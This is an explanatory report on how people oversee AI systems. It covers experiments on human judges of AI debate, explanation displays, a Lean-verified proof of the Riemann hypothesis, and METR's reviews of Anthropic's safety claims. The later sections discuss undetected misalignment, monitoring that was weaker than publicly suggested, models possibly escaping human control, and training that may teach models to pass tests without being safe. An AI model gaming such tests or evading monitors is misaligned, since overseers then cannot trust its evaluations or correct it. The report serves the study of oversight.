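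The model was wrong in 192 cases, and people reached the right answer in 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer and stuck with it, so the person only had to accept it. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from what it told them. So people's own reasoning led them to the right answer in about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong. Catching contradictions will also stop working on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

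The second study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up that could in principle expose its mistakes.

The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them, and in the first wave of the experiment the lists made people slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

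More worryingly, after 20 minutes of searching, people trusted the AI's answers more than before, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms them may take this as support for the conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among freelancers in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

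Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. An average of only ten scores is weak evidence, but the difference in spread is more informative. It suggests that seeing the AI's answers pulled nearly everyone's score towards the AI's own, which helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. An organisation with good overseers may therefore want them to form a view before they see the system's answer.

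These were 2023 models. A current model would write better research suggestions, but its wrong answers would also be harder to refute. The judges' lack of expertise matters more than the models' age for interpreting the results. Doctors might have done much better on the medical questions, though they would face the same difficulty with a system that knows more medicine than they do.

### Can people learn to judge?

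In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that debate depends on human judges as much as on models, so researchers should study the judges, if necessary with people playing the part of the AI. They wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in another, and whether practice or training in avoiding bias makes people better judges.

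None of the experiments above compared trained judges with untrained ones, so they don't answer the last of these questions. Recchia and colleagues taught cross-examination to everyone in their first study, so it lacked an untrained group for comparison, as did the trials of AI literacy among doctors. Their freelancers answered enough questions that practice could have had an effect, but the main analyses compare the two groups rather than early answers with later ones.

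Some evidence suggests that the judge's ability matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) ran debates with language models as judges. More capable judges reached the right verdict more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Among their participants, people who were better with numbers also judged slightly better (r = 0.25), but this link disappeared when they adjusted for other factors.

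The researchers also tried to copy good judges by showing GPT-3.5 a participant's conversations and telling it to imitate that person's way of questioning. With the best participant as a guide, its accuracy on 72 new questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. That could be luck, because it was the best of 192 results. This participant's main technique was to keep the conversation going until the model reconsidered. People could easily learn to do this, but it may help less with newer models, which already reason at length before they answer.

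Testing judges is a reasonable way to select them, but it is too early to assume that a training course would produce good ones. A good trial would train a randomly chosen half of the judges, then measure every judge's d′ on questions in a subject the training did not cover.

### Showing people more of the AI's reasoning

Designers often try to help overseers by showing them more of the basis for an AI system's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and the AI's overall advice, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

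| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate advice, all explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People became more accurate with the richer displays, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often. Their d′ rose only from about 0.3 with the plainest display to about 0.4 with the richest. Someone who ignored the displays and always accepted the advice would have scored 75%. The separate advice reliably increased how often people accepted right advice and reduced how often they overrode wrong advice. Explanations increased how often people accepted right advice but had no clear effect on how often they overrode wrong advice.

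People treated agreement between the two separate assessments as a sign that the advice was right, and disagreement had no effect on their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. This design isolates the persuasive effect of agreement, but it may understate how useful the display could be, because disagreement between sources does signal trouble in many real systems. Overseers could use that signal, but they would have to learn to, because these participants did not examine the advice more closely when its sources conflicted.

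### A proof that nobody had to read

Formal proof is the strongest case for assisted oversight. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from certain well-understood exceptions, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of one half.

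The proof is 17 million lines long, so reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. A small program called a kernel checks each step. Fatigue, flattery and the author's record can't affect the check, which is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

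A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Programs can settle the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took under 28 minutes. He also confirmed that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, since an author could otherwise cheat by adding an axiom that assumes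 what he was supposed to prove.

People have to check the first condition. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that no program can confirm that the twenty or so lines stating the theorems say what mathematicians mean. A single wrong condition in those lines could make a theorem worthless. For example, a claim about every zero whose real part is both above one and below zero would be easy to prove, because no number fits that description.

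Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also includes three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. In two of them, a "less than" sign excludes some zeros that do not lie where the hypothesis would put them. A reader needs enough number theory to know that mathematicians exclude those zeros too, so the sign is not a loophole. Artificial Wasteland tests each condition by removing it and checking what the statement would then include. That technique seems teachable, but it only helps someone who knows what the statement should include.

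The overseer therefore needs demanding but narrow task expertise. This is the only example in this report where R in the inequality (the competence an overseer needs) stays the same as the system improves, because the twenty lines would be just as easy to read if a far more capable system had written the proof. R would rise only if AI systems began proving theorems about new concepts whose definitions people also had to check. The case is also an exception to the argument in *Comprehension Audits* that approval without comprehension is meaningless, because mathematicians can be certain that this theorem is true before any of them understands why.

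Few other tasks have such a checker, because few have both an exact definition of success and fixed rules for reaching it. No set of logical rules can determine from the pixels of a scan whether the patient is bleeding. An autopilot's designers can prove that its software follows their specification, but not that the specification covers the weather the plane will fly through.

The programmer's situation is closest to the mathematicians', since people can write specifications for code and prove that the code meets them. But a proof covers only the requirements someone wrote down. If she specifies a fast website and does not mention security, her agent can prove that the site meets the specification even if it stores customers' data unsafely. Tests have the same weakness and also cover only some of the possible inputs.

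### Judging a developer's evidence

Some overseers judge whether a developer has shown that its systems are safe enough to use, rather than checking the systems' outputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such a case through a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

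Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

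This was competent oversight, but it also shows how such oversight could fail. The reviewers could reach a reassuring conclusion without settling whether the models were aligned, because models that can't cause a catastrophe are safe either way. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Reviewers will then have to rely on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which these reviewers found inadequate.

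The reviewers also depended on the developer for their information. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the public version.

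The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Other experts cannot repeat METR's judgement from what it was able to publish, whereas they can inspect every line of the Lean proof.

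This work also has no answer key. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. A radiologist eventually learns whether her patient had a bleed, but reviewers who wrongly call a model safe may learn of it only through the disaster they were trying to prevent, so they get almost no feedback to help them improve.

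Even so, reviewers can often tell that an argument fails without knowing whether its conclusion is true. In May, METR (2026) judged that another part of an earlier Anthropic report, on AI systems that automate AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Training these overseers to find flaws in safety arguments may therefore be more useful than training them to estimate risk.

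### Trusting the aid

With good aids, overseers would spend less time learning to find errors and more time learning to write down exactly what they want, look for what a specification leaves out, and confirm or dismiss a specific objection. They would also need to know what the aid checks, what it tends to miss and how often it raises false alarms. Someone would have to plant errors to test whether the aid, as well as the overseer, still catches them.

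One objection is that an overseer who cannot judge the system must now judge the critic instead, and may trust it just as uncritically. The traffic light that helped Qazi's doctors came from three other language models, which the doctors could not check. Anthropic's risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Sutherland used Claude Code to check the Riemann proof, so one Anthropic system helped verify a proof that another had helped write.

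The objection is much weaker for the proof than for the other cases. Nobody has to trust Claude's part in the checks, because other people ran them separately with checkers that different authors wrote. A proof checker is also tiny compared with the system it checks, and its rules stay the same when a new model comes out. Trusting an aid instead of the system makes sense when the aid is simpler, fails for different reasons and changes less often.

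A critic built on a language model may have none of these advantages. It can be as complex as the system it reviews, and the two may overlook the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. When a coding agent and its critic run on the same model, an update to that model can change both the errors the agent makes and the errors the critic misses.
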